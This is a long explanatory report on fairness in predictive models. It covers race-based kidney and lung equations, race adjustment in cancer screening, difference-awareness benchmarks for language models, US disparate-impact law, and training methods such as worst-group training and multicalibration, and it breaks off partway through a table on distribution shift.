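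The adjustment mattered because American patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. A patient whose blood test gave 18 without the race term would qualify. With the race term, a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex would score 20.9 and would not qualify. A Black patient's unadjusted score had to fall to about 17.2 before they could start building up waiting time.

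In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended a kidney-function equation without race. The national transplant network required race-neutral calculations for new registrations in June 2022, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* describes. The requirement did not help Black patients already on the list, whose waiting time had started late, so transplant centers also had to adjust it.

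*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients who were eligible for this adjustment at one center. By April 2024, 109 of them (40%) had received credit for extra waiting time, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. Another 104 (38%) received none because the center lacked the laboratory records to show when their kidney function had crossed the threshold. The remaining 61 had already had a transplant, left the list or died.

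These figures come from a single center and measure waiting time rather than transplants. Patients are ranked for scarce organs partly by waiting time, so restoring time to one patient can move another down the list. Removing the race term from future calculations was simple, but undoing its past effects required old laboratory records that many patients didn't have.

### Race-neutral lung equations

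A lung function test compares how much air a patient can blow out with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* explains that older equations multiplied the expected value by 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients. Equations published in 2012 replaced these fixed factors with separate reference populations, but still gave expected values 10–15% lower for African Americans.

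Suppose the expected value for a white patient is 4 liters, and a clinic treats anything below 80% of the expected value as abnormal. A white patient who blows out 3 liters reaches 75%, which counts as abnormal. The old factor lowers the expected value for a Black patient to 3.52 liters, so the same 3 liters is 85% of the expected value and counts as normal.

The case for race-specific equations was that Black people have 12–15% lower lung function on average after accounting for age, sex and height, according to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*. But a lower average isn't necessarily healthy. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* describes childhood pollution and poor nutrition as more plausible causes than innate differences. If polluted air damaged a patient's lungs, comparing the patient with others who breathed the same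 air makes the damage look normal.

The stronger evidence comes from patient outcomes. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites studies in which low lung function had similar implications for mortality regardless of race, and race-specific equations predicted clinical events no better than race-neutral ones. In April 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations.

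These equations use one expected value for everyone of the same age, height and sex, roughly an average of the old ones, so they move Black and white patients in opposite directions. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* compared the two sets of equations on the same test results:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rated more severely impaired | 621 (22.8%) | 10 (0.2%) |
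| Rated less severely impaired | 7 (0.3%) | 1,100 (19.3%) |

A more severe rating can help or hurt a patient, depending on how it is used. Lung tests can affect disability benefits, insurance premiums, chemotherapy doses and eligibility for jobs such as firefighting. A Black applicant whom the new equations rate as impaired might gain a benefit and lose a job, and a white applicant might experience the reverse. The table counts changed ratings, so it shows only the likely direction of these effects, not how many people gained or lost benefits.

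*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, medical societies had also removed race from equations for cardiovascular risk and for vaginal birth after a cesarean. Two other societies refused to remove it from calculators for chest surgery and osteoporotic fractures, arguing that the loss of accuracy would disproportionately affect underserved populations.

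### When race corrects for poor records

The best evidence for keeping race in some models comes from cancer screening. A family history of colorectal cancer normally raises a person's own risk, but doctors record it less reliably for some patients. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know theirs, although slightly more of them developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

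The researchers built one model without race and another with it. The second model could give Black participants a different baseline risk and a different weight for family history. In the model without race, a reported family history multiplied everyone's odds of cancer by 1.26. In the model with race, it multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and by 1.02 for Black participants, for whom it was almost uninformative. Among people without a reported family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer of white participants.

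The blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants, and the aware model was better calibrated for both. Black participants made up 66% of the riskier half under the blind model and 74% under the aware one. A screening program that invited the riskier half would therefore have reached more Black people by using race, whereas using race in the kidney equation had the opposite effect.

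Ranking improved only slightly, from a 60.8% to a 61.1% probability that the model ranked a Black participant who developed cancer above one who did not.

Missing family histories are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppose a family history multiplies risk by 1.8, and a fraction h of the people without a recorded history actually have one. That group's average risk is then 1 + 0.8h times the risk of people with no family history. If h is 10%, the risk ratio between people with and without a recorded history falls only from 1.8 to about 1.67, far from 1.02. Missing histories alone would produce the 1.38 only if about 38% of the Black participants without a recorded history actually had a family history.

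Other errors probably contributed, such as people misreporting which cancer a relative had. Zink and colleagues also coded family history in other ways and added income, education and insurance to the model, and their main result held. They think unequal screening, access to care and environment also help explain the higher baseline risk. The study is therefore good evidence that removing race can hurt the patients it is meant to protect, but weaker evidence that incomplete records are the main reason.

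### Groups that lose by supplying their data

An attribute that improves a model on average can make it worse for some of the people who supply the attribute. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for what they call fair use. Let R<sub>g</sub>(h<sub>g</sub>) be the error rate for group g when its members report their group truthfully, and R<sub>g</sub>(h<sub>0</sub>) their error rate under a generic model without group data. For every group g and every other group k,

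R<sub>g</sub>(h<sub>g</sub>) ≤ R<sub>g</sub>(h<sub>0</sub>) and R<sub>g</sub>(h<sub>g</sub>) ≤ R<sub>g</sub>(h<sub>k</sub>)

The first condition means that no group would do better by withholding its data, and the second that no group would do better by claiming to be another group.

A model can easily break the first condition if it makes one adjustment for sex and another for age. In one of their constructed examples, all 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, while none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A generic model that predicts "healthy" for everyone makes 50 errors, none of them on young women. The best simple model that uses age and sex adds risk for being young and for being female. It finds all 50 cases and cuts total errors from 50 to 24, but it misdiagnoses all 24 young women because it adds both amounts for them.

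The same thing happened, to a lesser degree, in a model that screened 1,152 people for sleep apnea. Adding age and sex reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error for women over 60 from 19.3% to 21.9% and for men under 30 from 23.9% to 26.7%. The harm also appeared in test data.

In four of six clinical datasets, the standard method significantly raised the error rate of at least one group. Some of these results may be due to chance, since the researchers used a 10% significance level and one dataset had only 181 patients. Adding race and sex to another model, which predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, made predictions significantly worse for Black men and for men who were neither Black nor white. The error rate for the latter group would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race.

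If a group does worse when the model uses group membership, a simple remedy is to use the generic model's predictions for that group. A more flexible model can also help. Zink and colleagues let the weight of family history vary by race, which a single fixed adjustment for race could not have done. Training a separate model for each group allows still more flexibility, but leaves less data for each model.

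### Difference awareness in language models

For language models, the question is usually how a model should respond when a prompt mentions a group. Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. To answer correctly, a model must distinguish between two groups in half of the questions and treat them alike in the other half.

Four benchmarks are about facts, such as whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. The other four depend on values. In one, the model has to say who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota tribal member or a white American. In another, it has to say whether it is more harmful to assume that a man in a wheelchair failed to follow a discussion than to assume the same of a man with a briefcase.

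They use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first half in which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness is calculated as

correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

A model that distinguishes everywhere can have high difference awareness but will have low contextual awareness. Guessing gives about one third on both.

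Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o looked almost perfectly fair on older benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts telling a model to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every test. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

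Newer models have similar trouble. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* tested GPT-5.6-Luna on questions about which groups deserve extra help to enter an occupation. Its difference awareness fell from 76.8% to an average of 24.8% after prompts to reconsider its answer. The researchers then had models decide whether group membership was relevant before answering. This raised GPT-5.6-Luna's difference awareness to 89.7%, but the model classified group membership as relevant in 97% of the questions, when it was relevant in only half, and its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. On the questions about harmful assumptions, however, the two-step method raised difference awareness from 17% to 42% and overall accuracy from 57% to 69%.

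Training can also help. *DART* (2026) raised accuracy on these tasks from 39.0% to 68.8%. It also found that the model's explanations could become more harmful as its answers improved, so it added a stage to repair them.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, changed only how the answer choices were labeled and whether the model gave its answer before its reasons. On harmful assumptions, GPT-5.5's difference awareness ranged from 0.14 to 0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.51 to 0.64, so Claude scored higher in every format. On affirmative action, the ranges overlapped (0.70 to 0.88 for GPT-5.5 and 0.76 to 0.97 for Claude), so which model scored higher could depend on the format.

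The benchmarks also reflect values that not everyone shares. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark many of the "correct" answers wrong. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two main ideas of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification. In lending, Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* explains that a practice that disproportionately harms one group is lawful only if it is necessary for a legitimate business interest and no less discriminatory alternative exists.

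Reducing the risk of a disparate treatment claim can increase the risk of a disparate impact claim, and vice versa. If the health service were American, an aware model would invite a claim of disparate treatment because it would score two patients with identical records differently based on their ethnicity. A blind model would miss the 20 relapses in group B, which could support a claim of disparate impact where the law allows one.

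One compromise is to use ethnicity only for testing. The service could train several blind models and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups at similar accuracy. It could also replace a feature that works badly for group B. Neither step gives any patient a different score because of ethnicity. However, people disagree about whether choosing a model with group outcomes in mind is acceptable.

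The US Department of Justice made a version of this objection in a June 2026 opinion on employment law. HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026) reports the department's argument that liability for disparate impact alone is unconstitutional, partly because it may pressure employers to consider race to avoid being sued. Employers do face this pressure, but they can respond without racial preferences. For example, they can drop a test that predicts job performance poorly, which may help applicants of every race.

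### The federal position in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*). Agencies have since withdrawn most of their support for disparate-impact claims, but they cannot repeal statutes or overrule the Supreme Court.

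| Area of law | Federal agencies' position | Private claims of disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with federal funding (Title VI) | Several agencies have repealed their rules | Not available since a 2001 Supreme Court decision |
| Employment (Title VII) | The Justice Department considers impact alone an unconstitutional basis for liability | Still available |
| Credit | The consumer finance regulator holds that the lending law does not allow them | For the courts to decide |
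| Housing | The housing department has proposed repealing its rules | Still available under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |

The Justice Department repealed its Title VI rules in December 2025. Ogletree Deakins lists similar rules from the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor departments between May and July 2026. The Education Department followed in July (Ma, 2026, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*). The disparate impact standard had affected schools most in their discipline policies, since Black students are more likely to be suspended or expelled.

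The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the agency in charge of employment. The latest coverage, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, reports that the agency is sending the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines. For credit, Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* reports that lenders will face federal discrimination claims only where there is evidence of intentional bias.

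Private plaintiffs and state and local agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under some federal and state laws, according to Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*. Under the Justice Department's rule, statistics on outcomes may also still help prove intentional discrimination, as National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability Title VI Enforcement* notes.

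For an American hospital with federal funding, these changes reduce the risk of using a blind model with a large gap, but not the risk of using an openly race-aware model. They don't affect which model finds more relapses.

### Tests for using an attribute

Where the law permits a choice, the health service should start with a blind model and make group membership pass four tests.

The service should have a specific reason, causal or about data quality, why group membership changes the prediction. "Group B relapses more often" is not enough, because it doesn't explain why. For example, nurses could interview 50 group B patients with empty records and count how many had earlier illnesses. If most did, the service has a data-quality reason. It should then check whether a more direct feature, such as years in the records, works as well as group membership.

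Using ethnicity should also benefit every group, or at least not harm any. The service should train the model with and without ethnicity and compare the two on new patients, including combined groups large enough to measure. For the patients with empty records, the aware model finds 20 more relapses but leads to 30 more unneeded visits. The service counts a missed relapse as four times as harmful as an unneeded visit, so the aware model prevents 80 units of harm and causes 30. If places are limited, the service must also count the relapses it would miss among patients who lose a visit. Any group that does worse with the aware model should get the blind model's predictions.

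Patients should consent specifically to the model using their ethnicity. Someone may accept its use in an audit but not in a risk score, so the service should ask about each separately and use the blind model for anyone who refuses its use in the score. The service should also tell group B patients that the blind model may underestimate their risk, so that they can make an informed choice.

Finally, permission to use group membership should expire on a fixed date unless the attribute passes the tests again. If rural clinics start sharing their records next year, an empty record will mean the same thing in both groups, and the adjustment will send nurses to healthy people. Old adjustments can do harm for a long time before anyone checks them. At the transplant center, the largest correction to a patient's waiting time was 21 years.

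## Training a model that serves every group

Whatever inputs the health service allows, it must also choose what training should minimize. The usual choice is the average error over everyone in the data, but a small group has little effect on that average.

### Why average error favors large groups

Suppose the service wants to predict how far each patient's recovery will be from the regional norm, and a model can learn only an average. The true average is 0 in group A, which has 900 people, and 0.2 in group B. Patients vary around their group's average with a variance of 1, and no model here can predict that variation. Models differ only in the extra squared error, (prediction − true group average)².

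If group B has 100 people, giving everyone the same prediction m has an average extra error of

0.9m² + 0.1(0.2 − m)²

The average extra error is smallest at m = 0.02, where group A's extra error is 0.0004 and group B's is 0.0324, about 80 times as much. A prediction of 0.1, halfway between the groups, would give each group an extra error of 0.01. Ordinary training does not produce this prediction because that would nearly triple the average extra error, from 0.0036 to 0.01.

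The service could instead estimate group B's average from group B's records alone. With records from n people, that estimate has an expected squared error of 1/n. The service could also blend the two groups' averages, giving group B's average more weight as n grows. The table shows group B's expected extra error.

| People in group B | Shared estimate | Separate estimate | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
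| 10 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

When group B is small, the shared estimate stays near 0, so its squared error for group B's members is about 0.2² = 0.04. A separate estimate is therefore more accurate only when the group has more than roughly 25 people. In general, the threshold is the variance divided by the squared difference between the groups, so it would be 100 people for a difference of 0.1 and four for a difference of 0.5. The blend has a lower error than either alternative at every size, but finding the best weights requires knowing the true difference, so a real service would do somewhat worse.

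The halfway prediction of 0.1 is a worst-group compromise because it makes the larger of the two errors as small as a single prediction can. It helps group B when that group has fewer than about 100 people. When group B is larger, a separate estimate is better for it and does almost no harm to group A.

### Separate models

Real models weigh many features, and the best weights can differ between groups, as can the groups' averages. Many past appointments might be a sign of illness in the city, while few appointments might be a sign of untreated illness in the countryside. A linear model, which adds up features with fixed weights, can't represent both patterns. Adding group membership as a feature only lets the model raise or lower all of group B's scores by the same amount.

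Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, construct an extreme case in which one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions, so no linear classifier can do better than chance in both. Their remedy, which they call decoupling, is to train a separate classifier for each group. They also prove that for some data, the best shared linear classifier has an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher than the best pair of separate linear classifiers. The same holds for decision trees of limited size.

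A slight majority can determine which group a shared model serves. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives an example in which two groups, of 604 and 600 people, have opposite patterns of outcomes. Separate models have an error rate of 33% in each group. The most accurate shared model fits the larger group's pattern and has an error rate of 67% in the smaller group. Requiring a shared model to be equally accurate for both groups would level down, giving each an error rate of 50%.

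Ustun and colleagues say a service should use separate models only if no group would do better with the shared model or with another group's model. They call the first condition rationality and the second envy-freeness, and Suriyakumar and colleagues later adopted both for fair use. Both conditions concern errors on new patients, so meeting them on the training data isn't enough.

Ustun and colleagues prove that the conditions hold with high probability once every group is large enough. With 1,000 candidate models, two groups and a measured advantage of ten percentage points, their guarantee requires about 46,000 people in each group. Separate models can work with far fewer, as the table above suggests, so it is more practical to test them on records that the service kept out of training.

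Their own procedure starts with one model for everyone, splits the population by an attribute such as sex, trains a model for each branch, and continues splitting. It then discards any arrangement in which a group does significantly worse with its own model than with the shared model or another group's. On five datasets, the best version left no significant violations of this rule in the test data, while each of the five alternatives had violations on at least three datasets. For sleep apnea, it used two models for six groups and raised one group's accuracy by 31 points.

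The procedure assumes that a group prefers its model until the data show otherwise. A small group could therefore be stuck with a bad model if the test includes too few of its members to detect the problem.

Borrowing data from other groups reduces this risk. For group B, Dwork and colleagues minimize

(group B's total error) + θ × (everyone else's total error)

With θ = 0 the model ignores other groups, and with θ = 1 it treats everyone's records alike. They calculate when a group has enough data to set θ to zero. Let Δ be the most by which two groups can disagree about how much better one model is than another. The threshold is

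n = (2/Δ²) × ln(2 × number of candidate models ÷ δ)

where δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidate models and δ = 5%, this comes to about 530 people if Δ is 0.2 and about 2,100 if it is 0.1. The formula comes from a worst-case bound, so some borrowing may still help larger groups, as it did in the simple example.

The service can try several values of θ and keep the one that works best on held-out patients from group B. Dwork and colleagues tested this approach on datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature in place of a sensitive attribute. Without borrowing, separate models did significantly worse than a shared model on several datasets, and borrowing removed much of that disadvantage.

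Results on clinical data vary similarly. When Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a separate model for each group on six datasets, overall error fell by seven points on one dataset and rose by almost a point on another. The better method could also differ between groups in the same dataset. For patients with acute kidney injury, they compared separate models with a single model that used race and sex. Relative to a generic model, the single model reduced error for white men by 8.1 points, and separate models reduced it by 3.7. For Black women, the single model reduced error by 3.5 points and separate models by 33.1. The 33.1-point figure is very uncertain because the test set had only about 400 patients in six groups, but it is a reason to compare methods for each group.

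All these methods need to know each patient's group. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) learns the groups and their classifiers together, without demographic labels. One of its measures is the share of people whose assigned classifier does at least as well for them as the shared classifier and every other group's classifier. This avoids recording ethnicity, but the learned groups may not match any that the service is worried about.

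### Reweighting and worst-group training

If the service wants to keep one model, it can change how much each group counts in training. Let L<sub>g</sub> be the average loss in group g, where loss is the measure of error that training minimizes. The three main objectives are:

- Ordinary training minimizes the sum of (group g's share of the data) × L<sub>g</sub>.
- Reweighting minimizes the sum of w<sub>g</sub> × L<sub>g</sub>, usually with the same weight w<sub>g</sub> for every group.
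- Worst-group training minimizes the largest L<sub>g</sub>.

In the example with averages of 0 and 0.2, reweighting and worst-group training both choose 0.1. They differ when one group is harder to predict. Suppose the variance in group B is 1.1 instead of 1. Reweighting the groups equally still gives 0.1, but group B now has the larger loss for any prediction between the two averages, so worst-group training chooses 0.2. This raises group A's extra error from 0.01 to 0.04 and lowers group B's by only 0.01. When a group's high loss is mostly noise, worst-group training can therefore make predictions much worse for everyone else while barely improving them for that group.

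Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a practical algorithm for worst-group training. It keeps a weight q<sub>g</sub> for each group and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a group at random, and then a training example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e<sup>η × loss</sup>, where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
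3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, η is 0.1, and the losses stay at 0.2 for group A and 1.0 for group B. After 20 updates for each group, group B's weight is e<sup>1.6</sup>, or about five times, group A's. As group B's loss falls, its weight grows more slowly. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. It needs group labels during training, but the model can make predictions without them.

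Worst-group training alone does little to improve a large neural network. Such networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so the loss is close to zero in every group and no group stands out as the worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men were the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The networks from ordinary and worst-group training both classified nearly every training image correctly, but on new images each was only 41% accurate in its worst group.

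The remedy is regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The researchers made the usual penalty on large network weights 1,000 times as strong. Worst-group training then reached 87% accuracy on new images in its worst group, compared with 38% for ordinary training. Stopping the training early had a similar effect.

They also tuned each method over the same range of penalties and training lengths, and chose the version of each that did best on held-out data for its worst-performing group. The other two tasks were telling water birds from land birds and judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another.

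| Accuracy on new data | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Birds, worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair color, average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Hair color, worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentences, average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| Sentences, worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Tuning helped ordinary training only slightly. Reweighting came close to worst-group training on the two image tasks but did worse than ordinary training on the sentence task, where it seems to have overemphasized the rarest group. Reweighting is a sensible first attempt because it is simpler, but its results need checking.

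The tasks favored worst-group training because the researchers defined the groups by combining a known shortcut with the correct answer, which separated out the cases where the shortcut fails. Most of the water birds appeared over water, for example, so a model could do well on average by looking at the background but still do badly on the group of water birds on land. The gains may be much smaller where a model does badly on a group because the group's records are sparse or its outcomes are hard to predict.

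The service can detect some failures by tracking each group's loss on both training and held-out patients. If the model fits a group's training patients almost perfectly but does poorly on its held-out patients, it needs stronger regularization. In one of the bird models, accuracy was 15 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, but only one point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues partly corrected this by adding C/√n<sub>g</sub> to each group's loss, which gives small groups more weight in training. When they set C too high, the model did worse on the larger groups.

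Another warning sign is a group whose weight keeps rising while its loss barely falls. Its outcomes may be noisy or its labels wrong, so the service should check its records before letting it dominate the training.

### How multicalibration works

Multicalibration corrects a model's scores after training, so that they match the actual risks in many overlapping groups. The method that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 works roughly like this:

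1. For each group and each range of scores, compare the average score with the share of people who had the outcome.
2. Find a combination of group and score range where the gap, multiplied by the combination's share of the population, exceeds a tolerance α.
3. Add the gap to the score of everyone in that combination.
4. Repeat until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

For example, the blind model gave a risk of about 8% to all 550 patients with no earlier illnesses on record, but 5% of the 500 in group A and 40% of the 50 in group B relapsed. The first two corrections lower group A's scores to 5% and raise group B's to 40%.

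Suppose that 30 of these group B patients are rural and 15 of them relapsed, while five of the 20 city patients did. Among rural patients with scores near 40%, the actual risk is 50%, so the next correction raises their scores by ten points. That leaves only the 20 city patients from group B with scores near 40%. Their actual risk is 25%, so a fourth correction lowers their scores by 15 points. A correction for one group can expose an error in another, so the procedure has to repeat.

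The procedure must end, because every correction reduces the mean squared error of the scores. If the gap is d and the combination contains a share p of the population, the reduction is p × d². The procedure makes a correction only when p × |d| is greater than α, so each one reduces the error by more than α². The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/α² corrections. With α = 0.002, the limit is 250,000, though the example needs only four.

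The tolerance matters because of the size weight in step 2. The 30 rural patients are 3% of the 1,000 in the test, so their ten-point gap counts as only 0.003. With α = 0.01, the procedure would stop after two corrections and leave these patients' predicted risk ten points too low. With a lower tolerance, the procedure may be correcting for chance, because with only 30 patients the true risk could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

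When the method succeeds, a score of 30% means about the same for every group on the list, including combinations such as rural patients in group B. It doesn't guarantee this for groups that the list leaves out. The method uses a patient's groups to correct the score, so it produces an aware model, and the health service should apply the same tests to that model as to any other use of ethnicity. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, the method adjusts the scores to match them anyway.

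Multicalibration doesn't equalize error rates either. In the example, the corrected scores are accurate for both groups, but at the 20% threshold the model finds every relapse among the group B patients and misses all 25 in group A.

### MCGrad at Meta

Multicalibration normally requires someone to list the groups. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs only a list of features, such as age and country. Meta uses it in hundreds of models.

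MCGrad trains a series of small decision trees to predict the outcome from those features and the original model's score. Each tree corrects errors left by the earlier trees. Because the score is one of the inputs, a tree can detect, for example, that scores near 40% are too low for rural patients. MCGrad then repeats the process with the corrected scores. It stops when another round would not improve predictions on held-out data. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original model unchanged.

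Tax and colleagues first tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, measuring the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration across a large set of groups. MCGrad reduced this measure by 56% on average, compared with 12% for the next best method. On a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad's lead shrank to three percentage points (54% against 51%), although the other method had access to the list and MCGrad didn't. MCGrad also improved overall predictions, but some of that improvement probably came from adding decision trees to the original models, which were simple linear ones.

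The results at Meta are more convincing on this point. On one platform, 27 models already used decision trees and a simple correction that rescaled everyone's scores the same way. In live tests, replacing that correction with MCGrad produced significantly better results for 24 of them. On another platform, MCGrad improved log loss for 89% of 120 models. The median reduction was small for log loss, at 1.4%, but 54% for overall calibration error.

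Tax and colleagues report these production figures for each model's whole population, not by group. The figures show that multicalibration can make a good model more accurate at a very large scale, but not how much it helped any disadvantaged group. Some models got worse. In a second round of tests with 65 models, log loss rose by at least 1.75% for the worst tenth of models. Tax and colleagues looked at a sample of the models that got worse and attributed most of the problems to engineers' mistakes, such as training and testing on different populations.

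Tax and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hansen and colleagues, which found that a standard correction for the whole population often did about as well as multicalibration, and that multicalibration could make predictions less accurate. MCGrad's results in these tests contradict both findings, perhaps because its stopping rule prevents most of the loss of accuracy. A hospital with 1,000 records shouldn't expect the same results, since the smallest public dataset tested had 11,079.

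### Exact limits on gaps between combined groups

The methods so far reduce errors but set no limit on the gaps between groups. Němeček and colleagues set such a limit using mixed-integer optimization, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, such as a yes-or-no decision for each patient coded as 0 or 1. Given enough time, the software can prove that no better solution exists.

In their main training experiments, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, look for the most accurate linear classifier for which every combined group satisfies

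(share of people who are in the group and don't have the outcome) × |the group's false positive rate − the overall rate| ≤ γ

One of the datasets, drawn from the US census, has 56 million possible combined groups. Writing a constraint for each would be impractical, so the software starts with none. Whenever it finds a promising classifier, it searches for a group that violates the limit, adds a constraint for that group, and continues. Most groups never need their own constraint, because fixing the worst violations also brings the others within the limit. The software never needed more than 47 constraints on any of the five datasets.

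The loss of accuracy was modest, and in some cases negligible. On the training data, the classifiers met the limit almost exactly. On new data, the largest violations were slightly above the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times as large. The researchers also compared their method with the algorithm that Kearns and colleagues designed to prevent fairness gerrymandering. On one dataset, the older algorithm produced a less accurate classifier that exceeded the limit even on the training data. In separate tests, its search missed groups with notably larger gaps, so an unfair model could pass as fair.

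The main drawback is that neural networks are far too large for this method. Němeček and colleagues trained linear classifiers on data from 10,000 people at a time and gave the software four hours for each classifier. SAFER penalizes only gaps larger than chance would explain. It is easier to combine with ordinary training, but it doesn't enforce a limit on the gaps.

The limit also uses the weighting by group size that Himmelreich and colleagues criticized, so it protects small groups only weakly. It applies to false positives, so the service would have to replace it with its own minimum true positive rate.

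### Comparing the methods

| Method | Group labels | Data | Cost | Effect on the best-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | For training and prediction | Many records from every group, or fewer with borrowing | One model to train and check per group | Usually little or none |
| Reweighting | For training | Enough to avoid memorizing the smallest group | Very low | Often some loss of accuracy |
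| Worst-group training | For training and tuning | The same as for reweighting | Under 5% more running time, plus tuning | Often some loss, which can be large if another group is noisy |
| Multicalibration | For training and prediction, though MCGrad needs only features | Enough in each group and score range | Low with MCGrad, higher with long lists of groups | Usually small, and sometimes a gain |
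| Exact limits | For training | Thousands of records | Hours, for simple models only | Some loss if the limit forces a trade-off |

Nobody has compared all five on the same clinical data, so the health service can't choose from published results alone. It should first tune an ordinary model with strong regularization and record its true positive rate and calibration in each group as a baseline.

The best method depends on what is wrong. If a feature means different things in different groups, the service should try separate models with borrowing between groups. If the model relies on a shortcut that fails for a small group, reweighting or worst-group training is more promising. If the model ranks patients well but scores some of them too low, as with the empty records, multicalibration can correct those scores without changing the rest of the model.

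### When to collect more data

More data from group B is often better than any of these methods. In the example with averages of 0 and 0.2, the best possible blend reduces group B's extra error from 0.039 to 0.020 when the group has 25 people. Data from another 75 people would reduce that error to 0.010 with a separate estimate and 0.008 with a blend, without increasing group A's error. The gains then shrink quickly, and reducing the separate estimate's error to 0.0025 would take another 300 people.

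The service can check whether it is in this position by training the model with a quarter, half and all of its group B records, and testing each version on the same held-out group B patients. If the error is still falling between half and all of the records, more records will probably help. If it has leveled off, the service should look for a different cause.

The model may be too rigid. If it must make the same prediction for both groups, adding group B records only moves that prediction toward group B. With 900 people in each group, the shared estimate would be 0.1, and both groups would still have an extra error of 0.01. In that case, the service needs both the new records and a model that can treat the groups differently.

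The records may also lack the necessary information. A thousand more group B patients with empty records would give a more precise estimate of group B's 40% risk, but they wouldn't help the model predict which patients will relapse. Getting the missing histories from the patients' earlier clinics might. More records also wouldn't help if staff recorded planned check-ups as relapses, because the new records would contain the same error.

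Where more records would help, the service should start with the rural group B patients whose relapses the model misses. The easiest group B patients to add are probably those who live in the city and see a doctor regularly. Their records would improve the model's average performance on the group, but might do little for the rural patients. If another hospital already treats many similar rural patients, training a model jointly with it may be quicker than waiting for new cases.

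## Moving a model to a different population

The methods so far assume that future patients resemble the ones in the records. Suppose the health service trains its model at the city hospital, confirms that the model finds a similar share of relapses in groups A and B, and then starts using it at the rural hospital. The patients there are different, and the staff may record their information differently. A distribution shift is a difference between the population a model is trained on and the population it is used on. Such a shift can make a model unfair even when its accuracy barely changes.

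### Five kinds of shift

| What changes | Usual name | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the hospital serves | Demographic shift | Group B is a tenth of the city's patients and half of the rural hospital's | The features and risks within each group |
| Patients' features | Covariate shift | Rural patients are older | The risk of a patient with given features |
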